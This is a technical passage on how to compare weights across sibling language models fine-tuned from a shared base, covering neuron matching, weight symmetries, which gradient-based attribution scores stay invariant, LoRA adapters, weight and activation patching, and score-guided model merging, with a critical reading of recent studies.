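Subtracting model B's score for a weight from model A's makes sense only if the two weights are counterparts. The default is to pair weights by position, so that row 300, column 12 of a matrix in layer 20 of model A goes with row 300, column 12 of the same matrix in model B. This pairing would be meaningless for two networks that started from different random weights, because neuron 300 in one would have no more in common with neuron 300 in the other than with any other neuron.

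Parameters in two fine-tuned versions of one model can be matched by position because training preserves the order of neurons. If someone shuffled an MLP's neurons before training, moving each neuron's input and output weights together, the usual training algorithms would produce the same network as without the shuffle, but with its neurons in the shuffled order. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that this holds for any algorithm whose updates don't depend on a neuron's position, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

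The order of the neurons at the end of training therefore comes from their order at the start, and models A and B both started from Llama-3.1-8B. To swap two neurons, fine-tuning would have to move each one's weights to where the other's were. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so if two neurons' weight vectors have equal length, they are about 1.4 times that length apart, but fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their pretrained values.

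### Evidence that siblings stay aligned

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct test. In Llama models, each MLP has two matrices that read the input (the gate and up projections) and one that writes the output (the down projection). For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between every row of one model's up projection and every row of the other's, then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest similarity. They measured how closely this pairing agreed with the identity pairing, which matches each neuron with the one at the same position in the other model.

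The test covered 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, including siblings, the agreement was far too strong to have arisen between independently trained models. But because each of the 32 layers has thousands of neurons, the test can give a tiny p-value even if many neurons have lost their match. The share of neurons whose best match is at their own position would be more useful for comparing attribution scores.

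Less direct evidence comes from *linear mode connectivity*. Two models have this property if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. The usual measure is the loss barrier, where $L$ is the loss:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

If the siblings' neurons were in different orders, the midpoint would average unrelated neurons and probably perform badly. A barrier near zero therefore suggests that parameters can be matched by position. It also makes path attribution between the siblings easier to trust.

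Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on the same task. Two classifiers trained from scratch did have a barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights, so sharing initial weights wasn't enough without pretraining. On photographs, the distance in weight space was 193 between the fine-tuned pair and 815 between the pair trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned pair's features were much more similar in the first block of layers (0.82) than in the last (0.16).

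*Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that fine-tuned versions of one language model checkpoint are good candidates for linear connectivity because they share a long training history, but that this is not guaranteed. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, in random directions. Benchmark scores hardly changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. The stable region was narrower along the line from Qwen2.5-7B to a version fine-tuned on general instructions.

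Those lines run from a starting model to one descendant, not between siblings. The flat region also depends on marking answers right or wrong, since Chen and colleagues found that likelihood-based measures changed smoothly. On the panda problem, the gap between the scores for "2" and "4" could therefore change along a path even while accuracy stays constant.

Siblings can also have a barrier between them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied many versions of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final classifier, yet they fell into clusters, with low loss within each cluster and barriers between them. One cluster relied on word overlap, so it tended to accept any conclusion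 made of the same words as the premise, while the other was sensitive to syntax. Juneja and colleagues report in a footnote that a neuron-matching algorithm found no reordering to apply. A barrier between siblings may therefore mean that they solve the task differently, which is what a comparison is meant to find, rather than that their neurons have moved.

### Rewriting a network without changing its function

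Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The simplest weight symmetry is reordering neurons, and attention heads can be reordered in the same way. Another symmetry, rescaling, applies even if every neuron keeps its place. A neuron with the activation function ReLU outputs $\max(0, a\cdot x)\,d$, where $a$ holds its input weights and $d$ its output weights. Multiplying $a$ by a positive number $c$ and dividing $d$ by $c$ doesn't change the output, because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0,z)$.

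The neurons in Llama models are gated and output $\sigma(a\cdot x)\,(b\cdot x)\,d$, where $a$ is a row of the gate projection, $b$ is a row of the up projection, $d$ is a column of the down projection, and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve. Rescaling $a$ changes the shape of the response, and no change to $b$ or $d$ can undo this. However, multiplying $b$ by a nonzero factor and dividing $d$ by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Li and Shen (2026) include this in their list of transformer symmetries in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Mixing several neurons together is not a symmetry, because the activation function acts on each of them separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) makes this point about rotations of an MLP's hidden layer, which the weights cannot fully absorb.

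Attention heads allow much more freedom. At each position it attends to, a head applies its value matrix $W_V$ and then its output matrix $W_O$, with no activation function in between, so only the product matters. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O M)(M^{-1} W_V)$$

The rows of $W_V$ are therefore only one choice of coordinates for the head's internal space. When several heads share a value matrix, as in Llama-3.1-8B, they must also share $M$.

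The query and key matrices would have the same freedom without rotary position encodings, which most current models use to represent word order. These encodings insert a rotation between the two matrices that depends on the distance between the tokens, so $M$ cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of dimensions. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. They also proved that, outside a negligible set of weights, an attention layer has no symmetries other than these, the value-output changes and the reordering of heads.

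One symmetry applies to the whole network. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and Li and Shen describe how to rotate this vector throughout the model without changing its output. They first merge the gains of the normalisation layers into the matrices that follow them. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a rotation, but compression software may. Kim (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026) notes that common compression methods rescale neighbouring layers or rotate the internal representation before they remove anything. A fine-tuned version that someone has compressed and republished may therefore no longer be in the base model's coordinates.

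### Which scores stay the same

In the two-weight network, rescaling left gradient times weight unchanged, and the same holds for any neuron. Let $w$ be one of the weights that the rescaling multiplies by $c$, so that $w' = cw$. Since $w = w'/c$, the chain rule divides the gradient by $c$, and the two factors cancel:

$$w'\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w'} = (c\,w)\left(\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right) = w\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

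The same argument applies to the neuron's output weights, with $1/c$ in place of $c$. Each weight's score therefore stays the same, while its squared gradient changes by a factor of $c^2$ or $1/c^2$.

For an invertible change inside a head, single weights no longer keep their scores but their sum does. Take one column $v$ of the value matrix, with gradient $g$. The change replaces $v$ with $v' = M^{-1}v$. Since $v = Mv'$, the chain rule gives the new gradient $g' = M^\top g$, and

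$$v'^\top g' = v^\top (M^{-1})^\top M^\top g = v^\top g$$

The sum over each column is unchanged, and so is the sum over the whole matrix. The same steps show that the sum over each row of the output matrix is unchanged. The two matrices have the same total, and both totals estimate the effect of removing the head's output, so adding them counts the head twice, as in the two-weight network.

Scores based on the weight change don't have this property. In that network, the earlier weight went from 1.0 in the base model to 1.2 in model A, with a gradient of 5. Doubling model A's weight and halving the neuron's output weights leaves the function unchanged and gives a weight of 2.4 with a gradient of 2.5. Gradient times weight is still 6.0, but gradient times weight change rises from 1.0 to $(2.4 - 1.0)\times 2.5 = 3.5$.

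Mixing coordinates has the same effect on a sum. Suppose a column of the value matrix is $(1, 1)$ in the base model and $(1, 2)$ in model A, where its gradient is $(3, 1)$. If the change of basis adds the column's second entry to its first, model A's column becomes $(3, 2)$ and its gradient becomes $(3, -2)$.

| Score | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times weight, original | 3 | 2 | 5 |
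| Gradient times weight, after the change | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| Gradient times weight change, original | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times weight change, after changing model A only | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Gradient times weight change, after changing model A and the base | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Applying the same change to the base model restores the original sum. This also works for path attribution, because a linear change of coordinates maps the straight path to the straight path between the new endpoints. Scores measured from the base therefore require all three models to be in the same coordinates, as they are when fine-tuning starts. Some ambiguity remains, because training can also move a model along a symmetry.

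How much rescaling matters in practice depends on the score. Kim rescaled the heads of several trained text classifiers without changing their predictions, then ranked the heads by the size of their gradients. Across 66 tests, the top three heads before and after rescaling had a median overlap of one in three. For one model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the two rankings led to prunings that differed in four of 22 heads. One pruned model had 50.92% accuracy, close to chance, and the other had 94.84%. Multiplying the size of each gradient by the size of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling, gave the same top three heads before and after in every test.

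These results come from deliberately rescaling one model, not from comparing two fine-tuned versions, and Kim found milder imbalances in published checkpoints. Two versions fine-tuned from the same base also inherit the same imbalance, so the distortion between them is probably smaller. Even so, there is little reason to accept the distortion, because multiplying each weight by its gradient avoids it.

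The proofs give the smallest unit for which gradient times weight is safe to compare in a Llama-style model:

| Part | What can change without affecting the function | Smallest safe unit |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Order of neurons; scale of up and down weights | A single weight, once the neurons match |
| A head's value matrix | Any invertible change, undone in the output matrix | A column |
| A head's output matrix | Any invertible change, undone in the value matrix | A row |
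| A head's query and key matrices | One rotation and one rescaling per pair of dimensions | The two entries of a pair in one column |

Whole neurons, heads and layers are also safe to compare, since they are made of these units. A single row of the value matrix is not, although it looks much like a row of the up projection. Using matrix rows as units, as Arora and colleagues do, is therefore more reliable in the MLPs than in the value matrices.

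Treating the product $W_O W_V$ as the parameter lets one measure a head's change since the base model without using coordinates. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses such products to characterise heads without running the model. The product of the query and key matrices needs more care with rotary encodings, because two heads can have the same product at distance zero and still attend differently to distant tokens.

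### Comparing LoRA adapters

The two factors of a LoRA adapter have the same freedom as a head's value and output matrices. In the notation used earlier,

$$UV = (UM)(M^{-1}V)$$

for any invertible $M$, which is why the entries to compare are those of the merged matrix $W_0 + UV$. When merging, one has to include the fixed number by which LoRA software scales the product, as it may differ between the siblings. Merging also allows a comparison between a LoRA model and a sibling from full fine-tuning.

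Suppose model B's factors are the negatives of model A's. The minus signs cancel in the product, so the two models are identical. Yet halfway along the straight line between the two pairs of factors, both factors are zero, which removes the adapter and leaves the base model. A path between the merged matrices has no length, so every score is zero, as it should be for identical models.

Totals over a factor are still usable. If $Z$ is the gradient with respect to the merged matrix $W$, the gradient with respect to $V$ is $U^\top Z$, and summing gradient times weight over all of $V$ gives

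$$\sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,(U^\top Z)_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} (UV)_{ij}\,Z_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} (W - W_0)_{ij}\,Z_{ij}$$

The right side is the merged matrix's gradient times its weight change, so adapters can be compared layer by layer without merging them, but not entry by entry. Comparing them component by component also fails, because $M$ can freely mix the components. A rank-16 adapter has 16 components, each a column of $U$ with the matching row of $V$. When Kim mixed the components of six trained adapters this way, the predictions stayed the same, but using the factor gradients to identify expendable components could give different results. Kim's alternative scores the whole product and is unaffected by the choice of $M$, but it doesn't score individual components. Finding directions that two adapters share requires jointly decomposing their merged weight changes.

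### A procedure for matching

The following steps combine these results. No single study here tests the whole sequence on two siblings.

1. Check that the models have the same architecture and vocabulary, and that both descend from the same checkpoint.
2. Merge any adapters, and use uncompressed weights. If one model's normalisation gains have been merged into the next matrices, do the same for the others.
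3. Match each sibling's neurons and heads to the base model's without using their positions.
4. Compare the result with the identity matching, and keep the identity unless it clearly loses.
5. If it does lose, reorder the sibling, confirm that its outputs are unchanged, and only then compute weight changes.

For step 3, the standard method is *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which its authors developed for networks trained independently of each other. One version matches activations. It runs both models on the same inputs and finds the reordering $P$ of one model's neurons that brings their activations closest to the other's. If each row of $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ holds one neuron's activations over all inputs, this means maximising

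$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\big(Z_A Z_B^\top\big)_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ of one model goes with neuron $j$ of the other, and 0 otherwise. This is a linear assignment problem, the same problem as allocating workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist for it. Choosing the nearest neighbour for each neuron separately would be simpler, but two neurons could then end up with the same partner.

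Another version matches neurons by their weights instead of their activations, so it needs no data. This is much harder in an ordinary multilayer network, because reordering one layer changes the inputs of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard, and instead improve the matching one layer at a time, which takes seconds to minutes. Two fine-tuned versions of one model avoid most of this difficulty if they share the coordinates of the residual stream, because reordering the neurons of one MLP then affects no other layer. Each MLP becomes its own linear assignment problem. Cosine similarity is a sensible measure because positive rescaling doesn't affect it. For attention heads, Li and Shen compare the query-key and value-output products, so changes of basis inside a head don't affect the comparison.

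Weights are better than activations for matching neurons between the two models. Activations depend on the prompts, and a neuron that is inactive on all of them could be matched to any neuron. If a neuron matches the one at the same position in the other model by weights but not by activations, it may be worth examining, since fine-tuning may have given it a new role or new inputs.

Step 4 should default to the identity, which pairs each neuron with the one at the same position, because an unrestricted search can always find slightly better pairings by chance. For example, if neurons 5 and 9 are near copies, swapping them might raise the similarity from 0.97 to 0.98, but it would also create two weight changes that fine-tuning never made. In a genuine reordering, by contrast, many neurons should match almost perfectly at other positions.

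If reordering turns out to be necessary, it is best to align each sibling with the base model instead of with the other sibling, so that all three share the same coordinates. Zhu and colleagues offer a way to check the result. They match neurons once by their gate activations and once by their up activations. A reordering has to move both sets of weights together, so true counterparts should be matched to each other both times.

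Weight matching can fail to align models that were trained independently. Li and Shen tested two such language models from the Pythia family, each with a billion parameters. The loss barrier between them was 4.60 without alignment and 4.75 after weight matching. It fell to 0.23 only when Li and Shen trained rotations and other continuous symmetries to lower the loss along the path between the models. If keeping the original parameter order fails and weight matching finds nothing better, the two most likely weren't fine-tuned from the same model, and no reordering will make their scores comparable.

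### Added tokens, missing layers and long training

Fine-tuning sometimes adds tokens to the vocabulary, such as markers for the turns of a conversation. Each new token adds a row to the matrices that read and write tokens. If models A and B add different tokens, both will probably put them in the first free row, and matching by position will pair two unrelated tokens. These rows should be matched by the token's text instead. A token that only one model added has no counterpart in the other, and its weight change from the base is undefined, so the score for its row belongs in a separate list. The added token can still affect the comparison by taking probability away from every other token, but this doesn't change the difference between the model's output scores for "2" and "4".

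Pruning removes neurons or layers, so the positions of the remaining ones shift. Meta pruned Llama-3.1-8B to make Llama-3.2-3B. Zhu and colleagues compared every MLP in one model with every MLP in the other and identified which of the original 32 layers the remaining 28 came from. In the first layer, the 8,192 remaining neurons came from all over the original 14,336, not from the first 8,192. Once the remaining parts have been matched, a missing neuron or layer can be treated as one whose output weights are zero, which has exactly the same effect. This doesn't work if pruning has also narrowed the residual stream, because the remaining rows of weights then have different lengths in the two models.

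Some models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Reordering the experts and the router's rows in the same way also leaves the model's output unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning should preserve the order of experts for the same reason it preserves the order of neurons, but conversion between file formats might not. It makes sense to match whole experts first, including their router rows, and then the neurons inside each matched pair.

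Positional matching can still hold after long continued training. Llemma, a maths model descended from Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training, and Zhu and colleagues still found overwhelming agreement with the identity matching, which pairs each neuron with the one at the same position. But a neuron can keep its position while its role changes. Path scores measured from the base model are also harder to trust after so much training, because the trained model has moved further from the base. Comparisons of siblings like these should report the share of neurons that match themselves for each layer, since an average could hide a few layers where the pairing fails.

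## Testing contributions by swapping weights between models

A gradient score predicts the effect of replacing a unit's weights with those from another model. *Weight patching* makes the swap and measures the effect. The method requires matching units, which are normally at the same positions in two models fine-tuned from the same base. Each swap requires a separate run of the model, so researchers usually swap heads, neurons or layers rather than single weights.

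### One swap, step by step

The model that supplies the weights is the *donor*, and the model that receives them is the *recipient*. Testing one unit takes four steps:

1. Give both models the same tokens and record the target quantity $f$ for each.
2. Copy the unit's weights from the donor into the recipient, leaving the recipient's other weights alone.
3. Run the altered recipient on the same tokens and record $f$ again.
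4. Divide the change in the recipient by the gap between the two original models.

For a unit $c$, donor weights $\theta_D$ and recipient weights $\theta_R$, the score is

$$E(c) = \frac{f(\theta_R \text{ with } c \text{ from } \theta_D) - f(\theta_R)}{f(\theta_D) - f(\theta_R)}$$

A score of 1 means that copying this unit alone removes the difference between the recipient and the donor, and a negative score means that copying it increases the difference. In the panda example, the gap between the scores for "2" and "4" was 1.0 in the base model and 5.0 in model A. If copying one of model A's neurons into the base model raises the gap to 1.8, that neuron's score is (1.8 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.2.

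*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies how the Pythia language models learn to finish a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone, after the text has mentioned Mary once and John twice. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin copied the query, key, value and output weights of one attention head from the final checkpoint into an early one. In the 160-million-parameter model, this raised the score for the right name minus the score for the repeated one from −0.753 to 0.849. The difference at the final checkpoint is 3.790, so copying the head closed 1.602 / 4.543, or 35%, of the gap. The figures for the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models were 68% and 41%. This experiment compared checkpoints from one training run, but the same calculation works for two fine-tuned versions of one model.

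Dividing by the gap is a problem when the two models nearly agree, because a prompt with a tiny gap gets a huge score and can dominate an average over prompts. Models that give the same answer while relying on different weights have this problem, so for them it is safer to report the undivided change in $f$.

### Adding a change and removing it

Copying one unit's weights from model A into the base model adds that unit's weight change without any of the others. This tests whether the change is *sufficient* for some of the effect. The reverse swap copies one unit's base weights into model A, which tests whether the change is *necessary*. Sufficiency and necessity are both matters of degree, and one unit can score high on one test and zero on the other.

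The reason is interaction. For two weight changes, define the interaction term as

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

In the earlier two-weight network, model A doubled $w_1$ and model B doubled $w_2$, and either change alone raised the output from 1 to 2. Putting both changes into one network gives

$$I = 4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$$

Without interaction, the two changes together would give 3, not 4. (For the step from A to B, the interaction was −1 because $w_1$ falls on that step.)

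This also explains why the same weight can have different effects in the base model and in a sibling. Model A's $w_1$ adds 1 to the base model's output but 2 to model B's, because model B multiplies it by a larger $w_2$. A neuron's effect in a language model likewise depends on its input from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output, and fine-tuning may have changed either.

Taking "all the other weight changes" as the second change gives a useful identity:

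$$\underbrace{f(\theta_A) - f(\theta_A \text{ without } c)}_{\text{necessity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big(f(\theta_0 \text{ with } c) - f(\theta_0)\big)}_{\text{sufficiency}} \;=\; I(c, \text{ all other changes})$$

A unit that is more necessary than sufficient depends on partners. A unit that is more sufficient than necessary has substitutes.

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied layers 13 to 18 of UltraMedical, a medical model, into its parent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The parent's accuracy on 1,273 medical exam questions rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to UltraMedical's 73.0%. When they instead copied the parent's layers 13 to 18 into UltraMedical, its accuracy was 73.8%, no worse than before. The interaction is about −7.3 percentage points. The medical training in UltraMedical's remaining layers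 was enough for the whole improvement. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that layers 13 to 18 were very important, while someone who ran only the second would have concluded that they were irrelevant.

### Swaps between siblings

Copying a neuron from model A into model B adds A's weight change and removes B's. Suppose the gap between "2" and "4" is 2.0 in model B, 1.6 if one neuron returns to its base weights, and 2.4 if that neuron takes model A's weights. The direct swap raises the gap by only 0.4, but relative to the base weights, A's change contributes 0.8 and B's contributes 0.4. Testing the base, A and B versions of a unit inside each sibling separates these effects but requires one more run per unit. This design follows from the definitions, and none of the studies here has tried it on two siblings.

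The closest published experiment, also by Lee and colleagues, swaps whole blocks of layers. They used six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning-trained version. The last two apparently each derive directly from the base model. In each set, they looked for a run of neighbouring layers where reasoning training had most changed how the model's activations relate to one another, then copied those layers from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned one.

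On average, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 maths problems used to choose the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Blocks of equal width that did not overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average. Blocks placed where the weights had changed most also gave lower mean accuracy than the chosen layers in all 18 comparisons, which fits earlier evidence that large weight changes are a poor guide to importance.

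The swapped blocks cover 15% to 35% of the layers, so they give little evidence about particular neurons or heads. The models also wrote their own solutions, so the donor and recipient had different inputs after the first token on which they differed. The gains are evidence about maths ability in general rather than the weights behind any one prediction.

### Swapping activations instead of weights

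*Activation patching* across models copies a unit's output, not its weights, from one model to another while keeping the prompt fixed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching. It tested the method on entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds which object, by copying outputs into Llama-7B from two models fine-tuned from it, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. Copying the outputs of one group of heads, called Value Fetcher heads, was enough to raise Llama-7B's performance to the level of either fine-tuned model.

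This locates the improvement in the heads' outputs, but their weights may not have caused it. In the two-weight network, the product after $w_2$ is 2 in model A and 1 in the base model. Copying this activation into the base model closes the whole gap, but copying the weight $w_2$ has no effect because fine-tuning didn't change it. In general, for a row of weights $w$ with input $x$, activation patching sets the row's output in the base model to $w_A \cdot x_A$, while weight patching sets it to $w_A \cdot x_0$.

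Weight patching can miss the contribution of a late neuron that has learned to respond to a signal only the fine-tuned early layers produce. The neuron scores about zero when copied into the base model, because the signal is missing there. Tests that add single changes to the base model are therefore likely to favour early layers, whose inputs are nearly the same in both models. Removing a change from the fine-tuned model avoids this problem, since the signal is still present.

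### Which weights carry instruction following

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of swap in three pairs of models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. They ran some further checks on Qwen, Mistral and Gemma pairs. Their six tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They are to avoid commas, add a title, write several sections, use quotation marks, highlight a number of sections, and write in English capitals.

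Sun and colleagues based their target quantity on an internal direction, because an instruction like "use only capitals" governs a whole answer and the score of one next token would measure it poorly. To find the direction, they ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the residual stream vectors at one token position. They did this at each candidate layer and kept the direction that best restored the behaviour when added to the base model's activations. It came from the middle or later layers, usually layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model. The target quantity is the similarity between a model's vector at that layer and the chosen direction. The other IFEval tasks gave directions too weak to use, so the results apply to instructions with a clear direction of this kind.

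The swapped units are neurons and heads. Swapping a neuron moves its gate, up and down weights together, so any rescaling between the up and down weights is carried over and does no harm. Swapping a head moves only its query and output weights, because heads in the 3B and 8B models share keys and values. The head swap therefore leaves out any changes fine-tuning made to the keys and values. It also assumes that the head's internal coordinates are the same in both models, since the donor's output matrix is applied to the recipient's values.

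On the capitals task, activation swaps pointed mostly to heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while the weight-based scores pointed to neurons in early layers. The two lists overlapped little, and the pattern was the same in the 8B and 13B models. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons contain the ability and that the middle heads collect and route it.

To test this, they disabled the top-ranked units in the instruction-tuned model and, separately, copied them into the base model. For units before the layer where they measured the direction:

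- Disabling a few heads chosen by activation swaps badly damaged the behaviour, but copying those heads into the base model restored little of it.
- Disabling the neurons chosen by weight-based scores also did severe damage, and copying them restored much more.

For later layers, the measure was how close the next-token predictions came to those of the instruction-tuned model. Losing the neurons in these layers was again damaging and copying them was again effective, while copying attention heads restored little.

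The copying results are good evidence that the early neurons' weights can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the ability is located mainly there, because early layers have an advantage in this kind of test. The comparison of lists is also somewhat uneven, since a list drawn up to predict the effects of weight swaps should do well when the test is a weight swap. It is not entirely clear from the description whether the disabling experiments switched units off or restored their base weights. Only restoring the base weights is the necessity test defined above, because switching a unit off also removes what it learned in pretraining.

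The early neurons also worked as a group. Disabling a fairly small set of them could make the behaviour collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for it. Swapping units one at a time can miss such groups, and there are too many combinations to test them all, since the 8B model's 458,752 neurons already form about 105 billion pairs. This is one reason to learn a mask over all units together.

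As further support, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads ranked highest by activation swaps and traced which earlier neurons' weight changes contribute to each one. For the 3B model, the traced neurons overlapped with the directly scored neurons by 35% on average and 54% for the best head. However, some of this overlap is built in, because the tracing score is, by the chain rule, a part of the direct gradient score. It multiplies a neuron's weight change by the gradient of an objective for the head, and that objective is defined by the gradient of the same target quantity that the direct score uses.

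### How well gradients predict the swaps

For screening, Sun and colleagues multiply each weight's gradient by its change, sum the products over each unit, and divide by the same gap. They take the gradient at the base model, so the result estimates sufficiency. A gradient at the fine-tuned model would estimate necessity.

The table compares this score with exact swaps on three consumer graphics cards, with results averaged over the six tasks. Agreement is the share of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons that both methods select.

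| Model and unit | Agreement | Time for exact swaps | Time for gradient scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, heads | 66% | 6.4 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 8B, heads | 67.5% | 18 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 13B, heads | 66% | 52 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 3B, neurons | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| 8B, neurons | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| 13B, neurons | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

All of these are far above chance, which for neurons would be below 1%. There is little reason to use gradients for heads, because testing all of them exactly takes less than an hour. For neurons the saving is enormous, but in the two larger models about half of the true top 1,000 are missing from the gradient list. (An appendix describes the second comparison as one between MLP layers instead of neurons, so these figures need some caution.)

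The missing half matters because Sun and colleagues ran exact neuron swaps in only a few cases, so most of their neuron rankings, including those used to map early and late layers, are gradient scores. The disabling and copying experiments don't have this weakness because they change the chosen units directly.

For two siblings, it is sensible to screen neurons by gradient and then swap a shortlist several times longer than the final list. Swapping a random sample of low-ranked neurons as well would show how often the gradient screen misses an important one. The gradient and swap results might agree less for siblings than they do in the table, because siblings differ by two sets of weight changes instead of one.

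### Merging siblings by their scores

Sun and colleagues also scored the same heads and neurons in three models that were each fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B: WizardLM for instructions, WizardMath for maths, and a version trained on the Code Alpaca programming data. They wanted to merge the three into one model, taking each head or neuron mainly from the model in which it scored highest.

The rule first replaces negative scores with zero. If $s_k(c)$ is then the score of unit $c$ in expert $k$, that expert's share of the merged unit is

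$$\alpha_k(c) = \frac{s_k(c)}{\sum_m s_m(c)}$$

and the merged weights are the average of the experts' weights with these shares. A neuron that scores 0.06 in the maths expert and 0.02 in the code expert takes three quarters of its weights from maths and one quarter from code. If no expert has a positive score, all get equal shares. Embeddings, normalisation weights and the output layer also get equal shares.

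The table gives average results over six benchmarks. "Best rival" is the best of five established merging methods, and "plain average" gives every expert an equal share everywhere. The last two columns leave out IFEval and average the other five published scores.

| Experts merged | Score-guided | Best rival | Plain average | Score-guided, without IFEval | Best rival, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
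| Code and instructions | 37.8 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Code and maths | 33.2 | 33.7 | 29.8 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| Instructions and maths | 37.7 | 36.7 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 37.8 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 36.9 | 38.1 |

The score-guided merge has the best overall average in three of the four combinations, which Sun and colleagues present as external support for their scores. Its lead comes entirely from IFEval, the benchmark on which they developed the method. When IFEval is excluded, at least one other method does slightly better every time.

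The plain average is a fairer comparison, because its shares also sum to one and only the allocation differs. The score-guided merge beats it in all four combinations, with or without IFEval. So uneven shares help, but they could help even if the scores were meaningless. Equally averaging two unrelated weight changes of the same size gives a change only about 70% as large as either one, whereas taking a unit from a single expert keeps its full change. Shuffling the computed shares among the units would test this. If the shuffled merge did as well, the scores would not explain the improvement. Sun and colleagues don't report such a test.

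Even a successful control would not show that the scores explain either sibling. Merging the code and instruction experts gave 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 35.5 for the instruction expert alone and 23.6 for the code expert. Simply averaging their weights gave 40.3. A merged model can do better than either source, presumably because their weight changes interact, so the quality of a merge is a poor measure of what a unit did in its original model.

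Comparing scores across siblings also requires a common scale, and it is unclear whether these scores share one. Each score is a fraction of that expert's own gap from the base model, so 0.06 in one expert and 0.02 in another may be fractions of very different quantities. Sun and colleagues do not say which target quantity they used for the maths and code experts. The shares also discard absolute size, so scores of 0.0003 and 0.0001 give the same split as 0.3 and 0.1. The rule can still be a practical way to merge models, but someone comparing two siblings needs the raw scores, including negative ones, for one target quantity on the same prompts.

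### Finding a behaviour and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) questioned whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows which weights to edit. They located facts by causal tracing, which corrupts a model's activations and then restores them in small groups of layers to see where the right answer returns. They then edited facts with ROME, which rewrites weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, and checked whether editing worked better at the layers that tracing had marked.

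In the language model GPT-J, ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. Editing therefore succeeds at almost every layer, including layers that matter little according to tracing, so there is very little variation in success for tracing to predict.

Weight swaps partly address this objection because they test a change to the weights, whereas causal tracing only restores activations. If copying a neuron's weights from model A into the base model produces the right answer, then changing that neuron's weights is one way to produce that answer in the base model.

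But the swap tests only one alternative setting, the donor's. In the two-weight network, $w_2$ scores zero as a source of model A's improvement because A's fine-tuning left it unchanged. Raising $w_2$ to 2 in the base model, as model B's fine-tuning did, also doubles the output. An editor can choose any values, so a unit that scores zero could still be a place to edit. A zero score shows only that this fine-tuning run did not put the improvement there.

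Removing a behaviour is even harder, as the reverse swap in UltraMedical showed. Anyone who wants to delete an ability has to run the removal test, preferably on sets of units large enough to include those that can substitute for the others.

### Recipients that no training produced

Every altered recipient is a network that nobody trained, like the points on a path between two models. During training, the recipient's other weights adapted to the unit that was replaced, and the donor's unit adapted to the donor's other weights. When model B outputs 4 with model A's $w_1$, the swap has a real effect, but that effect is measured in a third network that behaves like neither A nor B.

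In Lee and colleagues' Llama set, the recipient still solved only 56% of the problems it could previously solve after they copied in layers from outside the chosen region, compared with 80% for the chosen layers. When they copied the last eight layers of a reasoning model into UltraMedical, its medical accuracy fell sharply and it often repeated itself. However, the hybrids in all three Ministral sets solved some competition problems that neither the donor nor the recipient had solved.

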